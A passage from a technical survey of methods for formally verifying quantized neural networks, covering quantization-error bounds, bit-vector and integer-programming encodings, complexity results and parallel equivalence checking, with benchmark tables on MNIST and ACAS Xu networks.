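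The next step is the activation function. A ReLU neuron in the original network can be always active, always at zero, or either, depending on the input. A quantized neuron also has an upper clipping limit, which raises the number of cases to six. QEBVerif therefore needs rules for 3 × 6 = 18 combinations, each giving a safe range for the difference after the activation.

The tool can carry these ranges as plain intervals or as linear expressions in earlier neurons. Linear expressions (the paper's "symbolic method") are usually more accurate but slower. If the final range lies within the required tolerance, the proof is finished. Otherwise, QEBVerif encodes both networks as a MILP problem, adds the ranges already found to narrow the search, and passes the problem to a solver. With this second stage, the method is complete as well as sound. Zhang and colleagues tested it on networks with 310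 to 4,890 neurons, quantized to between 4 and 10 bits.

A small example in the paper shows why the analysis has to include activations. The network has two inputs and one hidden layer, and uses 4-bit numbers. Over the nine integer inputs within one step of (9, 6), the largest quantization error is 0.067 when both weights and activations are quantized, but 0.044 when only the weights are. A tool that handled only weight errors would report a bound about a third too low for the network that runs on the chip.

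For classifiers, QEBVerif bounds only the change in the predicted class's output, but reusing a proof under the margin rule also requires bounds for the rival classes. If the "stop sign" output has changed by less than 0.1 but the change in "yield" is unknown, the network's answer could still be different. Engineers can solve this by checking every output, and Huang, Yang and colleagues modified QEBVerif's code to do so.

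The quantization scheme is harder to fix. QEBVerif assumes that every scale is a power of two and every zero point is 0, and it leaves the final output unrounded. Huang, Yang and colleagues call this a toy scheme and warn that conclusions based on it may not apply to networks quantized with standard software. The driving-computer toolchains described earlier use general scales and zero points. If the scheme differs only in rounding the final output, and no output is clipped, engineers can add half an output step to the bound. For other differences, they need a new analysis.

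### Zonotopes and the joint treatment of rounding and clipping

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) bounds quantization error with zonotopes. A zonotope describes each neuron's value as a centre plus several noise terms, each a fixed coefficient times an unknown between −1 and 1. Two neurons can share an unknown, so the method tracks how their values vary together. For example, if one neuron's value is 3 + e and another's is 2 + e, their difference is exactly 1. Using a separate interval for each neuron would place the first between 2 and 4 and the second between 1 and 3, so their difference could be anything from −1 to 3.

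Weighted sums keep this form exactly, but rounding and clipping don't. The simple approach is to approximate rounding first and clipping second, which adds two noise terms for every neuron and overestimates the error twice. Debbas and colleagues treat them as a single function, a staircase with a flat stretch at each end, and enclose it between two parallel lines:

λx + μ − e ≤ clip(round(x)) ≤ λx + μ + e

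Here x is the neuron's value before rounding, measured in integer steps. The slope λ, offset μ and error e depend on the range of x. If the whole range lies below the lower clipping limit or above the upper one, the output is constant and e is zero. If the range lies between the limits, the output is within half a step of x, or constant if no rounding threshold falls inside the range. In the remaining three cases, the range crosses the lower limit, the upper limit or both. The paper proves that its two lines are as close together as possible in every case.

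For a neuron whose value lies between −3 and 4, with a lower clipping limit of 0 and an upper limit well above 4, the formulas give a slope of 0.62, an offset of 0.77 and an error of 1.08. Approximating rounding and then clipping with the standard zonotope rules gives an error of 1.27 and an extra noise term. The improvement is modest for one neuron, but every quantized neuron in the hidden layers needs this step.

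The lines still allow impossible values, such as negative outputs. A constrained zonotope excludes them by adding inequalities, in this example 0 ≤ y ≤ 4 for the output y. This gives narrower bounds, but finding them requires solving two linear optimization problems for each network output. If solving one takes more than two seconds, the tool uses the ordinary zonotope's bound, which is wider but still sound.

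Debbas and colleagues compared both kinds of zonotope with QEBVerif's symbolic method, without its MILP stage. They used ten networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that researchers often use as a benchmark. Each network has five inputs, six hidden layers of 50 neurons and five outputs. The table gives the average width of the proved error range (smaller is better) and the average running time, both taken over 6-bit, 8-bit and 10-bit versions. A radius of 1 is 1/256 on the networks' input scale.

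| Radius | QEBVerif, symbolic | Constrained zonotope | Ordinary zonotope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8.5 (0.42 s) | 1.4 (0.09 s) | 2.3 (0.001 s) |
| 6 | 14.9 (0.49 s) | 4.7 (0.17 s) | 7.7 (0.001 s) |
| 13 | 74 (0.61 s) | 112 (0.41 s) | 175 (0.003 s) |
| 19 | 194 (0.64 s) | 327 (0.54 s) | 512 (0.001 s) |
| 26 | 435 (0.66 s) | 706 (0.69 s) | 1,108 (0.003 s) |

At radii of 3 and 6, constrained zonotopes gave much narrower bounds in less time. At radii of 13 and above, QEBVerif's older method gave narrower bounds, and at 26 it was also slightly faster. The advantage of constrained zonotopes at small radii comes largely from the 6-bit networks. At a radius of 6, they reduced the width of the bounds from 34.3 to 5.1 for 6-bit networks, but only from 7.6 to 5.1 for 8-bit networks. For 10-bit networks, QEBVerif's bounds were narrower, at 2.8 compared with 3.7.

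The zonotope method is probably weak at larger radii because it analyses the two networks separately, with independent unknowns, and subtracts at the end. Its final error range therefore also contains the spread of each network's outputs. At a radius of 19, going from 6 to 10 bits changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, which suggests that they were no longer a useful measure of quantization error. Sharing the unknowns for the inputs made almost no difference on average. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, use zonotopes that track the relationship between two networks throughout, but Debbas and colleagues don't test that approach on quantized networks.

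Since both methods are sound, a verifier can run both and keep the larger of the two lower limits and the smaller of the two upper limits for each output. Running both takes about a second on these networks. However, the test covers only one starting input, and camera networks have many thousands of inputs instead of five.

Because the zonotope method gives every output its own error range, engineers can use a less demanding margin rule. Suppose quantization changes output k by an amount between l_k and u_k. Class c is then certain to beat class j if

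f_c(x) − f_j(x) > u_j − l_c

If the winner's error lies between −0.2 and 0.6 and the rival's between −0.5 and 0.1, a margin of just over 0.3 is enough. The original rule uses a single δ, which would have to exceed 0.6, so it would require a margin of more than 1.2. When all outputs have the same error range, the required margin is the width of that range. For the ACAS Xu networks at a radius of 13, this margin is roughly 74 even with the better method.

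### Choosing a number format from a proved tolerance

Engineers can also first calculate how much error a property tolerates, then choose a number format that stays within that limit. In the doctoral thesis *Optimization and Code Verification for Embedded Systems Based on Intelligent Controllers* (University of Tlemcen, Algeria), Bachiri (2025) computes these tolerances for all 45 ACAS Xu networks and chooses a format for one of them.

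The method first proves a safety property of the original network with Marabou, a verifier for networks over the real numbers. It then adds a perturbation to the network's outputs and repeats the proof with increasingly large perturbations until the proof fails. The largest perturbation for which the proof succeeds is the tolerance. A second tool, Popinns, takes this tolerance as the permitted error, uses a solver to choose the number of fractional bits for each neuron, and writes the integer program in C.

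A tolerance t requires about log2(1/t) fractional bits of accuracy in the output, rounded up. The strictest tolerance for each network ranged from 0.027, which requires 6 bits, to 0.000001, which requires 20. By this count, 6 bits would be enough for the output of 24 of the 45 networks, though the numbers inside a network may require more.

One property can determine the number format of an entire network. In the first ACAS Xu network, three properties tolerate errors of about 0.001 and so need 10 bits. A fourth, which requires the network to report "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far away, tolerates errors of only 0.000001 and so needs 20 bits. Engineers could consider whether that property needs to hold right up to its boundary before adopting the longer format.

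Two properties concern an aircraft directly ahead, and neither tolerated an error above 0.053 in any network. The narrowest average error range that Debbas and colleagues proved using zonotopes was 1.4 wide, so it includes errors of at least 0.7. The two studies cover different input regions, but if they use the same output scale, as they appear to, the proved bounds are more than ten times too wide to preserve these properties.

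Bachiri's method doesn't yet give a complete proof for the integer program. Popinns estimates each neuron's range by running sample inputs, and an input outside the sample could produce a larger value than the chosen format can hold. A sound version would compute the ranges with bound propagation, and Popinns's developers plan a static analysis of this kind. Also, for the network with the 20-bit requirement, the C code printed in the thesis keeps only 6 fractional bits in its outputs. The outputs therefore move in steps of about 0.016, far more than the tolerance of 0.000001, so the printed program can't support the claim that quantization preserved every property.

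The thesis applies a related idea to a driving controller in HIGHWAY-ENV, a simple traffic simulator. It replaces the controller's integer network with one that uses fractions and allows for a bounded perturbation of the output. The solver Z3 then proved a property about the choice of manoeuvre in at most 18 minutes, while direct encodings of the integer network took more than 24 hours. But the tests used 19- to 21-bit numbers, and Bachiri concludes only that medium and long formats preserve the verified properties. An 8-bit driving network has much larger rounding errors, so its original version would have to satisfy the property by a correspondingly larger margin.

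## Encoding the integer network for a solver

When quantization error is larger than the original network's margin allows, engineers have to verify the quantized network itself. Most tools encode its integer arithmetic either as a formula over strings of bits, for an SMT solver, or as linear inequalities over whole numbers, for an integer-programming solver.

### Bit-vector formulas

A bit vector is a string of bits of fixed length, like the contents of a register. SMT solvers for bit vectors have built-in addition, multiplication and shifting, so a formula can copy a chip's arithmetic step by step. Henzinger and colleagues describe each neuron in three steps:

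a = Σ w_i x_i + b

h = ⌊a / 2^k⌋

y = max(0, min(2^N − 1, h))

Here a is the accumulator. Shifting it right by k places divides it by 2^k and rounds down. The last line clips the result to N bits. Because the lower limit is 0, this also applies ReLU.

The formula contains no approximation, so the method is sound and complete for networks that use this arithmetic. However, a shift can divide only by a power of two. The example neuron's combined scale is 0.01, which no shift reproduces. Shifting its accumulator value of 246 by six places gives 3 and by seven places gives 1, but the neuron outputs 2.

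Boolector, the SMT solver in these experiments, first tries quick search heuristics. If they fail, it rewrites every operation as logic on single bits and hands the result to a SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy it. Long sums are a problem at this stage because adding 784 products one after another creates a chain of 783 additions, each dependent on all the earlier ones. Adding the products in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, creates a balanced tree only ten levels deep. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, so this doesn't change the result. Giacobbe and colleagues had already reordered the sums this way, and their encoding is the baseline that Henzinger and colleagues set out to improve.

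### Three ways to simplify the formula

Henzinger and colleagues first use interval bound propagation to bound each neuron's value, then remove any clipping limit the value cannot reach. A neuron whose value is always negative before clipping becomes the constant 0, and one whose value always stays within the limits needs no clipping. The paper's printed condition for this last case has the two bounds swapped. The correct condition is a lower bound of at least 0 and an upper bound of at most 2^N − 1.

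The intervals also show how many bits each variable needs. In a k-bit network, a sum of n products can take up to 2k + log2(n) + 1 bits, which is 18 for the example neuron. If its inputs change by at most one step, the accumulator stays between 227 and 265, and 10 bits are enough, including the sign.

The remaining simplification reuses multiplications. If one neuron multiplies an input by 3 and another multiplies the same input by 6, the formula can compute the first product and shift it left by one bit to get the second. Such overlaps are common in quantized networks because weights have few possible values.

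The table shows the share of MNIST images that the solver decided, with a 6-bit classifier and the same SAT solver in both columns.

| Perturbation radius | Earlier encoding | With the simplifications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% |
| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% |

The median time for a decided image fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. Nearly all of the improvement came from removing unreachable limits. With every change enabled, the solver decided 318 of 391 images. It decided only 88 when the unreachable limits were kept, but 315 without the shorter variables and 316 without the reused products. Leaving out the shorter variables also cut the total time on decided images from 7.9 to 5.1 hours. Henzinger and colleagues suspect that shortening variables and reusing products both create extra dependencies between variables, which hinder Boolector's quick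 search.

### Integer programming for power-of-two scales

Integer-programming solvers have no shift or rounding operation. Mistry, Saha and Biswas (2022), in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, replace both with a pair of inequalities. If u is the accumulator divided by 2^F, the rounded value h is a whole number that satisfies

u − c ≤ h ≤ u, where 1 − 1/2^F ≤ c < 1

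Exactly one whole number h fits these bounds. For example, shifting 55 right by two places divides it by 4, which gives u = 13.75 before rounding down. With c = 0.75, h must lie between 13 and 13.75, so it is 13. A smaller c can make the encoding unsound. With c = 0.7, h would have to lie between 13.05 and 13.75, where there is no whole number. The solver would then rule out a possible input and could miss a counterexample.

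The integer programming solver stores every variable as a 64-bit floating-point number, whatever the network's format. Its running time therefore stayed roughly level as the format grew from 4 to 16 bits, while the bit-vector tool timed out on every case above 4 bits. On an 8-bit MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, the integer programming solver decided 92 of 100 cases within an hour and the bit-vector tool decided none.

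The result was different on the ACAS Xu networks, where integer programming was usually much faster but timed out more often. Out of 180 checks with a one-hour limit, integer programming timed out on 40 and the bit-vector tool on 5. On the checks that each tool finished, the median time was 3 seconds for integer programming and 98 seconds for the bit-vector tool.

Mistry and colleagues also compare their integer programming method with the improved bit-vector encoding from Henzinger and colleagues, but they overstate the difference. They report that the bit-vector method timed out on 82 of 400 MNIST images and 206 of 400 Fashion-MNIST images, while integer programming never timed out. They appear to have subtracted the number of images solved in the earlier paper from 400. But Henzinger and colleagues had attempted only 391 and 264 images, so the bit-vector method actually timed out on 73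 and 70, which is still worse than integer programming.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *QVIP*, use a different encoding, which has a yes-or-no variable for every value that a neuron can output. An 8-bit neuron starts with 256 of these variables, and exactly one must equal 1. Bound propagation then removes the values that cannot occur. QVIP supports only power-of-two scales, but its idea also works for the example neuron, whose output is 2 or 3 when each input changes by at most one step. That leaves two variables, v2 and v3:

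v2 + v3 = 1

y = 2·v2 + 3·v3

0.01·a < 2.5·v2 + M·v3

0.01·a ≥ 2.5·v3 − M·v2

M is a constant so large that an inequality has no effect when its M term is nonzero. The scaled accumulator must be below 2.5 if v2 is 1 and at least 2.5 if v3 is 1.

On a 6-bit network with 100 hidden neurons and a radius of 4, QVIP decided 81% of the images within two hours each, using one thread. The bit-vector tool from Henzinger and colleagues decided none. A second hidden layer made verification harder for both tools. On a 6-bit network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons, QVIP decided 98% of the images at radius 1 and 20% at radius 4. The bit-vector tool decided 42% and none, respectively.

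Henzinger and colleagues describe their MNIST classifier as having hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but Zhang and colleagues, who reused it, list a single hidden layer of 64. If Zhang and colleagues are right, the shares solved in the table above are for a smaller network than the earlier paper describes.

The hardest cases for QVIP had a radius close to the largest one at which the network is robust. Robustness is easy to prove at much smaller radii and easy to refute at much larger ones. A network with more bits can therefore be easier to verify. Using 28 threads, QVIP decided 4% of the images at radius 6 for a 6-bit network with layers of 64 and 32 neurons, but all of them for the 8-bit version, in half a second on average. The networks were trained with simulated quantization, and the versions with more bits were more robust, so a radius of 6 was probably further from their limit.

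QVIP can also find the largest robust radius for an image by repeatedly testing a radius halfway between one it has proved and one it has refuted. For networks with 64 hidden neurons and a limit of two hours per image, it found this radius for 68 of 100 images at 6 bits and 59 at 4 bits. The average radius was 9 at 6 bits and 5 at 4 bits. Engineers can use this measure to compare number formats that have similar accuracy.

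QVIP also accepts an input condition that lets a limited number of pixels take any value. This condition models dead camera pixels better than one that allows a slight change to every pixel. However, bound propagation then has to start from the full range of every pixel, so it probably removes few variables.

### EQV's constraints for PyTorch networks

PyTorch, a widely used framework for training neural networks, allows any scale and any zero point. EQV, the tool that Huang and colleagues built, was the first exact verifier to model this scheme. It breaks the integer neuron's rule, given earlier, into four steps:

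Scaling: y0 = z_y + (s_w · s_x / s_y) · Σ (w_i − z_w)(x_i − z_x) + b

Rounding: y1 − y0 ≤ 0.5 and y0 − y1 ≤ 0.5 − ε

Clipping: y2 = min(max(y1, lb), ub)

ReLU: y = max(y2, z_y)

The limits lb and ub are 0 and 255 for an unsigned 8-bit integer. All the variables are whole numbers except y0, which EQV eliminates by substituting its formula into the rounding constraints. The constraints use a small constant ε to express "less than" because these solvers usually accept only "less than or equal to".

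For the example neuron, y0 = 0.01 · (12·x1 − 7·x2). If x1 = 31 and x2 = 18, then y0 = 2.46, and the rounding constraints require y1 to be at least 1.96 + ε and at most 2.96. The only integer in that range is 2. If x1 is 32 instead, y0 is 2.58 and y1 must be 3. The constraints round exact halves up, so 2.5 becomes 3, but the vehicle's chip may round halves differently.

The value of ε matters in the same way as the value of c. The example neuron's y0 is always a multiple of 0.01, so ε can be at most 0.01. For example, inputs of 33 and 21 give y0 = 2.49. If ε were 0.02, y1 would have to lie between 2.01 and 2.99, which contains no integer, so the solver would wrongly rule out those inputs. A scale with more decimal places can require a much smaller ε. In a larger neuron with a combined scale of 0.0101, an accumulator of 5,099 gives 51.4999, which is only 0.0001 below the halfway point.

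Clipping and ReLU both need a maximum, which isn't a linear operation. To express m = max(p, q), EQV uses two variables, b_p and b_q, that can only be 0 or 1:

b_p + b_q = 1

m ≥ p

m ≥ q

m ≤ p + M·b_q

m ≤ q + M·b_p

EQV adds one more inequality, which these already imply. If b_p is 1, then b_q is 0, and the inequalities force m to equal p. Since m ≥ q, p must be at least as large as q. A minimum works the same way with the inequalities reversed. For the example neuron, the lower limit gives max(2, 0) = 2, the upper limit gives min(2, 255) = 2, and ReLU gives max(2, 0) = 2.

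PyTorch can merge ReLU with clipping by raising the lower limit to the output's zero point, and EQV does the same to use fewer variables. With a zero point of 10, for example, the merged step clips values to the range 10 to 255. EQV also folds batch normalization, a rescaling step that is fixed after training, into the neighbouring layer's weights.

These constraints can reproduce the counterexample from the first verification problem above. That specification requires an output of at most 0.26 when the first input is 31 or 32 and the second is 18. The output integer 2 represents 0.2 and 3 represents 0.3, so a violation needs y ≥ 3. The solver receives the neuron's constraints together with

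31 ≤ x1 ≤ 32, x2 = 18, y ≥ 3

and finds x1 = 32. If the input condition allowed only x1 = 31, there would be no solution, and the specification would hold.

An exact encoding can still produce an inexact answer, because integer-programming solvers use floating-point arithmetic and accept small constraint violations. With M = 1,000,000 and a tolerance of 0.00001, a binary variable b that should be 0 can be 0.00001, so the term M·b can reach 10, enough to change an 8-bit output by ten steps. Mistry and colleagues set the tolerance to one billionth, which would limit this slack to 0.001. Anyone judging a proof should ask for the tolerance and the values of M and ε. Engineers can reduce the risk by using the smallest M that the neuron's bounds allow.

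### Bound propagation and the search for counterexamples

EQV's bound propagation widens each range by half a step at both ends to allow for rounding. For clipping, it uses two ReLUs:

m = max(y1, lb)

y2 = ub − max(ub − m, 0)

If y1 is 278 and the upper limit is 255, the second line gives 255 − max(−23, 0) = 255. This substitution lets EQV use Marabou, which already has bound propagation for ReLU. Even when the ranges don't settle a case, they can establish before the solver starts that some neurons are always active or always at their lower limit.

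EQV also searches directly for counterexamples. A standard attack starts from an image and repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that most favours a wrong answer. It finds this direction from the slope of the network's output, so rounding causes the same difficulty as in training. Leaving out the rounding would restore the slope, but the values passed between layers would then be slightly wrong, and the error would grow with each layer. Huang and colleagues instead build a floating-point copy of the network that replaces Round(x) with

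Round(x) + x − detach(x)

The function detach returns its input unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when computing slopes. The last two terms cancel, so the value is still Round(x), but the slope is 1. For an input of 2.46, the copy outputs 2 and computes slopes as if the input had not been rounded.

The table shows how much each part of EQV helped on an MNIST classifier with three hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each entry is the number of images, out of 100, that were still undecided after five minutes per image.

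| Radius | Solver alone | With bound propagation | With bounds and search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 95 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 | 100 | 78 | 72 |
| 12 | 99 | 96 | 78 |
| 16 | 99 | 99 | 54 |

Bound propagation was decisive at radius 4, where most neurons can take only a few values. At radius 16, the ranges were too wide to help, but counterexamples were common enough for the search to find many of them. Neither bound propagation nor the search helped much with the cases in between. Bound propagation can also waste time. At radius 12, on a network with a single hidden layer of 100 neurons, adding it raised the number of undecided images from 31 to 36.

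### How large a network EQV can verify

Huang and colleagues gave EQV up to 30 minutes for each of 100 MNIST images. Each table entry lists the percentages of images that EQV proved robust, refuted and left undecided, in that order.

| Hidden layers | Test accuracy | r = 4 | r = 8 | r = 12 | r = 16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 × 100 | 97.72% | 96 / 2 / 0 | 89 / 9 / 0 | 62 / 28 / 8 | 33 / 57 / 8 |
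| 2 × 100 | 97.96% | 95 / 2 / 3 | 79 / 5 / 16 | 36 / 27 / 37 | 7 / 59 / 34 |
| 2 × 256 | 98.22% | 90 / 2 / 8 | 41 / 8 / 51 | 6 / 22 / 72 | 1 / 50 / 49 |
| 2 × 512 | 98.33% | 88 / 1 / 11 | 16 / 2 / 82 | 1 / 7 / 92 | 0 / 22 / 78 |
| 1 convolutional, 4 channels | 95.36% | 90 / 8 / 0 | 64 / 33 / 1 | 31 / 64 / 3 | 11 / 87 / 0 |

Some entries add up to less than 100, probably because they leave out images that the network misclassified.

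The network with two layers of 512 neurons was the most accurate but also the hardest to verify. At a radius of 8, about 3% of the brightness range, EQV proved only 16% of the images robust and left 82% undecided. The undecided images may well be robust, but a manufacturer can't count them as verified.

A longer time limit would probably not change this much. On the same network and radius, 87 images were undecided after five minutes and 82 after 30 minutes. Running the solver on 20 threads brought gains of less than 10%.

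A network of this shape has about 670,000 weights. Alpamayo 1.5, the driving model described earlier, has 10 billion, about 15,000 times as many. Its attention layers also use operations that EQV's constraints don't cover.

Networks of the same size can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify. In its developers' tests on an 8-bit network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons, QVIP decided every image at radius 4, taking 0.26 seconds per image on average. When Huang and colleagues ran QVIP on a network of the same shape at the same radius, 30 of 100 images were still undecided after five minutes. Different hardware can't explain such a large gap, so the training and the choice of scales must have mattered. A tool's published results on one network are therefore a poor guide to its running time on another, and engineers should try the tool on their own network early.

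### Why rounding makes the problem hard

In the original network, each ReLU neuron either passes its input on or outputs zero. Once a verifier fixes the case for every neuron, the whole network is linear. Finding a counterexample is then a linear program, a set of linear inequalities over real numbers, which solvers can handle quickly even with many variables. The problem is hard because there are so many combinations of ReLU cases.

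In a quantized network, rounding remains even after fixing which linear piece of the activation function each neuron is on. Each neuron's output must still be an integer, so the remaining problem is an integer program. An 8-bit neuron with clipping has 256 flat steps, compared with two linear pieces for a ReLU.

Ignoring the whole-number requirement can produce false alarms. With inputs of 31 and 18 and ε = 0.01, the example neuron's rounding constraints allow the output to be any real number from 1.97 to 2.96, although the chip always outputs 2. If the specification fails when this output exceeds 2.5, the linear program finds a violation that can't happen. The solver then has to split the problem into one case where the output is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. It may have to do this for many neurons, and each split can double the number of cases.

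### What complexity theory adds

Computer scientists classify problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. Deciding whether a network has a counterexample is in NP, because checking a proposed counterexample takes a single run of the network. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, and no known method solves them quickly in every case. PSPACE contains every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes, and researchers generally believe it includes problems much harder than those in NP.

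Verification is NP-complete for networks over the real numbers with linear specifications. Henzinger and colleagues proved that it is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks with bit-vector specifications, and concluded that quantization makes verification harder. Their proof encodes a logical formula as a network and stores whole truth tables in single numbers. A formula with 20 "for all" variables needs numbers of 2^20 bits, more than a million. The network's description stays short only because it gives the number of bits as a numeral, "1048576", and doesn't write out the bits.

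*The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) shows that the result changes when the network is already quantized, and the problem is then NP-complete. The network's description contains weights written out in the chosen format, so no number can be vastly longer than the description. A counterexample is therefore short enough to check quickly.

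| What the verifier receives | Linear specification | Bit-vector specification |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A network already quantized | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| An unquantized network and a fixed-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An unquantized network and a floating-point format with a fixed exponent length | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| An unquantized network and any floating-point format | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, exact class unknown |

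Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in complexity from NP to PSPACE to the richer specification language, not to quantization itself, as many people had misread the earlier theorem to mean. They also show that a bit-vector specification raises the complexity only when the number format is a separate part of the input. The earlier theorem gave only a lower bound, and the PSPACE-complete entries in the table are new.

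A vehicle's network has a fixed format, so it belongs in the first row, even if that format is a short floating-point one such as those on NVIDIA's Thor. In theory, exact verification of such a network is no harder than verification over the real numbers. But these classes describe only how worst-case difficulty grows, and quantized networks are still harder to verify in practice. Huang and colleagues found that a larger share of images stayed undecided for their quantized networks than for the originals.

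### Newer work

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proposes a more compact encoding for Ising solvers, which minimize an energy function over two-state variables called spins. The encoding needs log2(κ) spins, rounded up, for a neuron with κ pieces. An 8-bit neuron with 256 steps therefore needs 8 spins, compared with 256 yes-or-no variables in QVIP before bound propagation. Fewer variables don't guarantee a faster search, because the solver still has to find the right combination of values.

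Better bounds could help existing tools sooner. Debbas and colleagues tested their joint treatment of rounding and clipping only on quantization error, but EQV could use the same ranges in place of its separate steps for the two operations. Their recommended version adds two inequalities per uncertain neuron and runs 35–46% faster than their most detailed version, with ranges less than 0.6% wider. It rounds exact halves to the nearest even number, so engineers would have to adapt it to EQV's rounding rule first.

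The proofs in this section assume that the weights stay fixed, so they don't cover attacks that flip bits of the network. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (2025) addresses a different specification for these attacks.

### Choosing a method

The encoding has to match the network's arithmetic, which limits the choice more than speed does. A network with general scales and zero points, such as one from PyTorch, needs constraints like EQV's. If every scale is a power of two and every zero point is 0, QVIP and the encoding from Mistry and colleagues are also options. None of these tools handles 4-bit or 8-bit floating point.

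For 8-bit networks and linear specifications, integer programming is the better starting point because its running time depends little on the number of bits. Linear specifications include robustness, limits on a steering angle and minimum detection scores. Bit vectors are better when a specification refers to individual bits or when numbers wrap around on overflow, because integer programming can't easily express either. They are also worth trying on small networks with few inputs, as the ACAS Xu results show. For 1-bit networks, engineers can use a SAT solver directly.

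With any solver, it makes sense to search for counterexamples and run bound propagation first, because both need little computation and either can decide a case. In the experiments here, exact solving worked well for networks with about a hundred hidden neurons but became unreliable at several hundred, especially near the largest robust radius. For a larger network, engineers can verify a small component exactly, such as a controller with a few inputs, or use bound propagation alone and accept that it may leave some cases undecided. They can also prove a margin for the original network that is large enough to cover the quantization error.

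## Dividing the verification over many processors

When an exact solver runs out of time, engineers can give it more processors. Huang and colleagues ran EQV's solver and bound propagation on 20 parallel threads, which improved the results by less than 10%. The plain solver improved more with bound propagation and the counterexample search than with 20 threads. Extra processors can help more than this, but only if the work can be divided well among them.

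### Racing solvers and splitting problems

In portfolio solving, several solvers with different settings work on the same problem, and the first to finish supplies the answer. Huang, Yang and colleagues describe this as the basic way Gurobi, the solver inside EQV, uses its threads. Small changes in settings can alter a solver's running time enormously, so portfolio solving saves time when one configuration happens to be fast. But if 20 configurations each need between 50 and 70 hours, running them on 20 processors still takes at least 50 hours.

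Divide-and-conquer solving gives each processor a different part of the problem. Let φ be the formula that describes a counterexample. Engineers look for subproblems φ_1 to φ_K such that

φ has a solution exactly when φ_1 or φ_2 or … or φ_K has one

A solution to any subproblem refutes the specification, but a proof requires finishing every subproblem. Twenty processors can finish a 60-hour problem in three hours if it splits into 20 equal parts, but they still need 60 hours if one part keeps all the difficulty. Huang, Yang and colleagues say that such uneven splits are common, and that nine out of ten parts may take a few seconds each while the tenth is as hard as the original. A part can even take longer than the whole problem, because the solver's heuristics may suit it less well.

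### Why splitting on ReLU states works poorly

Verifiers for real-valued networks usually split the problem on ReLU neurons. One subproblem assumes a chosen neuron passes its input on, and the other assumes it outputs zero. Fixing every ReLU makes a real-valued network easy to check, but it doesn't remove the rounding in a quantized network.

For instance, when the example neuron's inputs change by at most one step, its ReLU is always active, so there are no cases to split, but the solver still has to choose between outputs of 2 and 3.

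Checking δ-equivalence is harder still because the problem contains both the original and the quantized network, and so twice as many ReLUs. Each split doubles the number of subproblems, so when Huang, Yang and colleagues tried this method on 336 processors, nine splits produced 512 subproblems, more than the processors could run at once. Most of the ReLUs had still not been fixed, and fixing even dozens of them can have little effect on the rest of the network. Some subproblems described combinations of ReLU states that no input can produce, and the solver had to spend time discarding them. Others were as hard as the original problem.

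### How EQEV divides the work

EQEV, the equivalence checker that Huang, Yang and colleagues built, splits on the networks' outputs instead. It first joins the two networks and adds a layer that subtracts one set of outputs from the other. Bound propagation then gives a range for each difference. If every range lies strictly between −δ and δ, the networks are δ-equivalent on the region. If any range lies entirely at or beyond either limit, they aren't. Otherwise, EQEV starts dividing the problem.

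Two networks with m outputs violate δ-equivalence when at least one of 2m inequalities holds. For each output k, these are

f′_k(x) − f_k(x) ≥ δ

f_k(x) − f′_k(x) ≥ δ

EQEV makes each inequality a separate subproblem. A handwritten-digit classifier has ten outputs and therefore 20 subproblems. Separating the inequalities also makes the problem easier to solve, because an "or" between them tends to slow down MILP methods.

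A classifier with few classes gives a manageable 2m subproblems, but an object detector has far more outputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a small detector that produces 125 numbers for each cell of a 13 by 13 grid. Those 21,125 outputs would give 42,250 subproblems before any further splitting.

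EQEV gives each subproblem a time budget. If the budget runs out, EQEV splits the subproblem by dividing the range of integers that the quantized output can take. The experiments used 14 parts, so if bound propagation had placed an output between 90 and 159, EQEV would create one subproblem for 90 to 94, another for 95 to 99, and so on up to 155 to 159.

Splitting the range of the quantized output works better than splitting that of the original output because the quantized range contains only whole numbers, so splitting has to stop at single values. Limiting the quantized output also limits the original. If the quantized output represents at most 6.4 and has to exceed the original by at least 1.7, the original can be at most 4.7. Huang, Yang and colleagues expect the parts to be about equally hard to verify, since each output depends on nearly the whole network.

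The published formula for this split can miss the highest value. With a range of 0 to 140 and 14 parts, it produces 0 to 9, 10 to 19 and so on up to 130 to 139, leaving out 140. A counterexample with an output of 140 would fall outside all 14 parts, and the tool could wrongly report a proof. Anyone relying on EQEV should check that its code covers the whole range.

EQEV keeps working on a subproblem after splitting it, running the original alongside its parts and using the result of whichever approach finishes first. The researchers had noticed that a solver was often close to an answer when its budget ran out, and that stopping it meant repeating most of the work in many smaller pieces.

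EQEV also uses portfolio solving, which runs several solver configurations at once on each subproblem in case one of them is slow.

A master process keeps track of the tree of subproblems and distributes them over the cluster. It sends every machine the basic formula once, then only the changes that define each new subproblem. The cluster had 21 machines with 16 processors each, 336 in total. At the start, each of the 20 subproblems has about 16 processors, enough to race many configurations. If none finishes within its budget, each is split into 14 parts, and the resulting 280 parts and the 20 larger subproblems have little more than one processor each.

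### Results on difficult cases

Huang, Yang and colleagues trained small classifiers on MNIST and quantized them with PyTorch's default settings. They chose tolerances close to the largest actual difference between each classifier and its quantized version, where cases are hardest to decide. Bound propagation alone settled none of these cases.

The table shows how many of 100 images were still undecided after 30 minutes per image. Each entry lists the counts for 20 threads on one machine, ReLU splitting on 336 processors, and EQEV on 336 processors, in that order.

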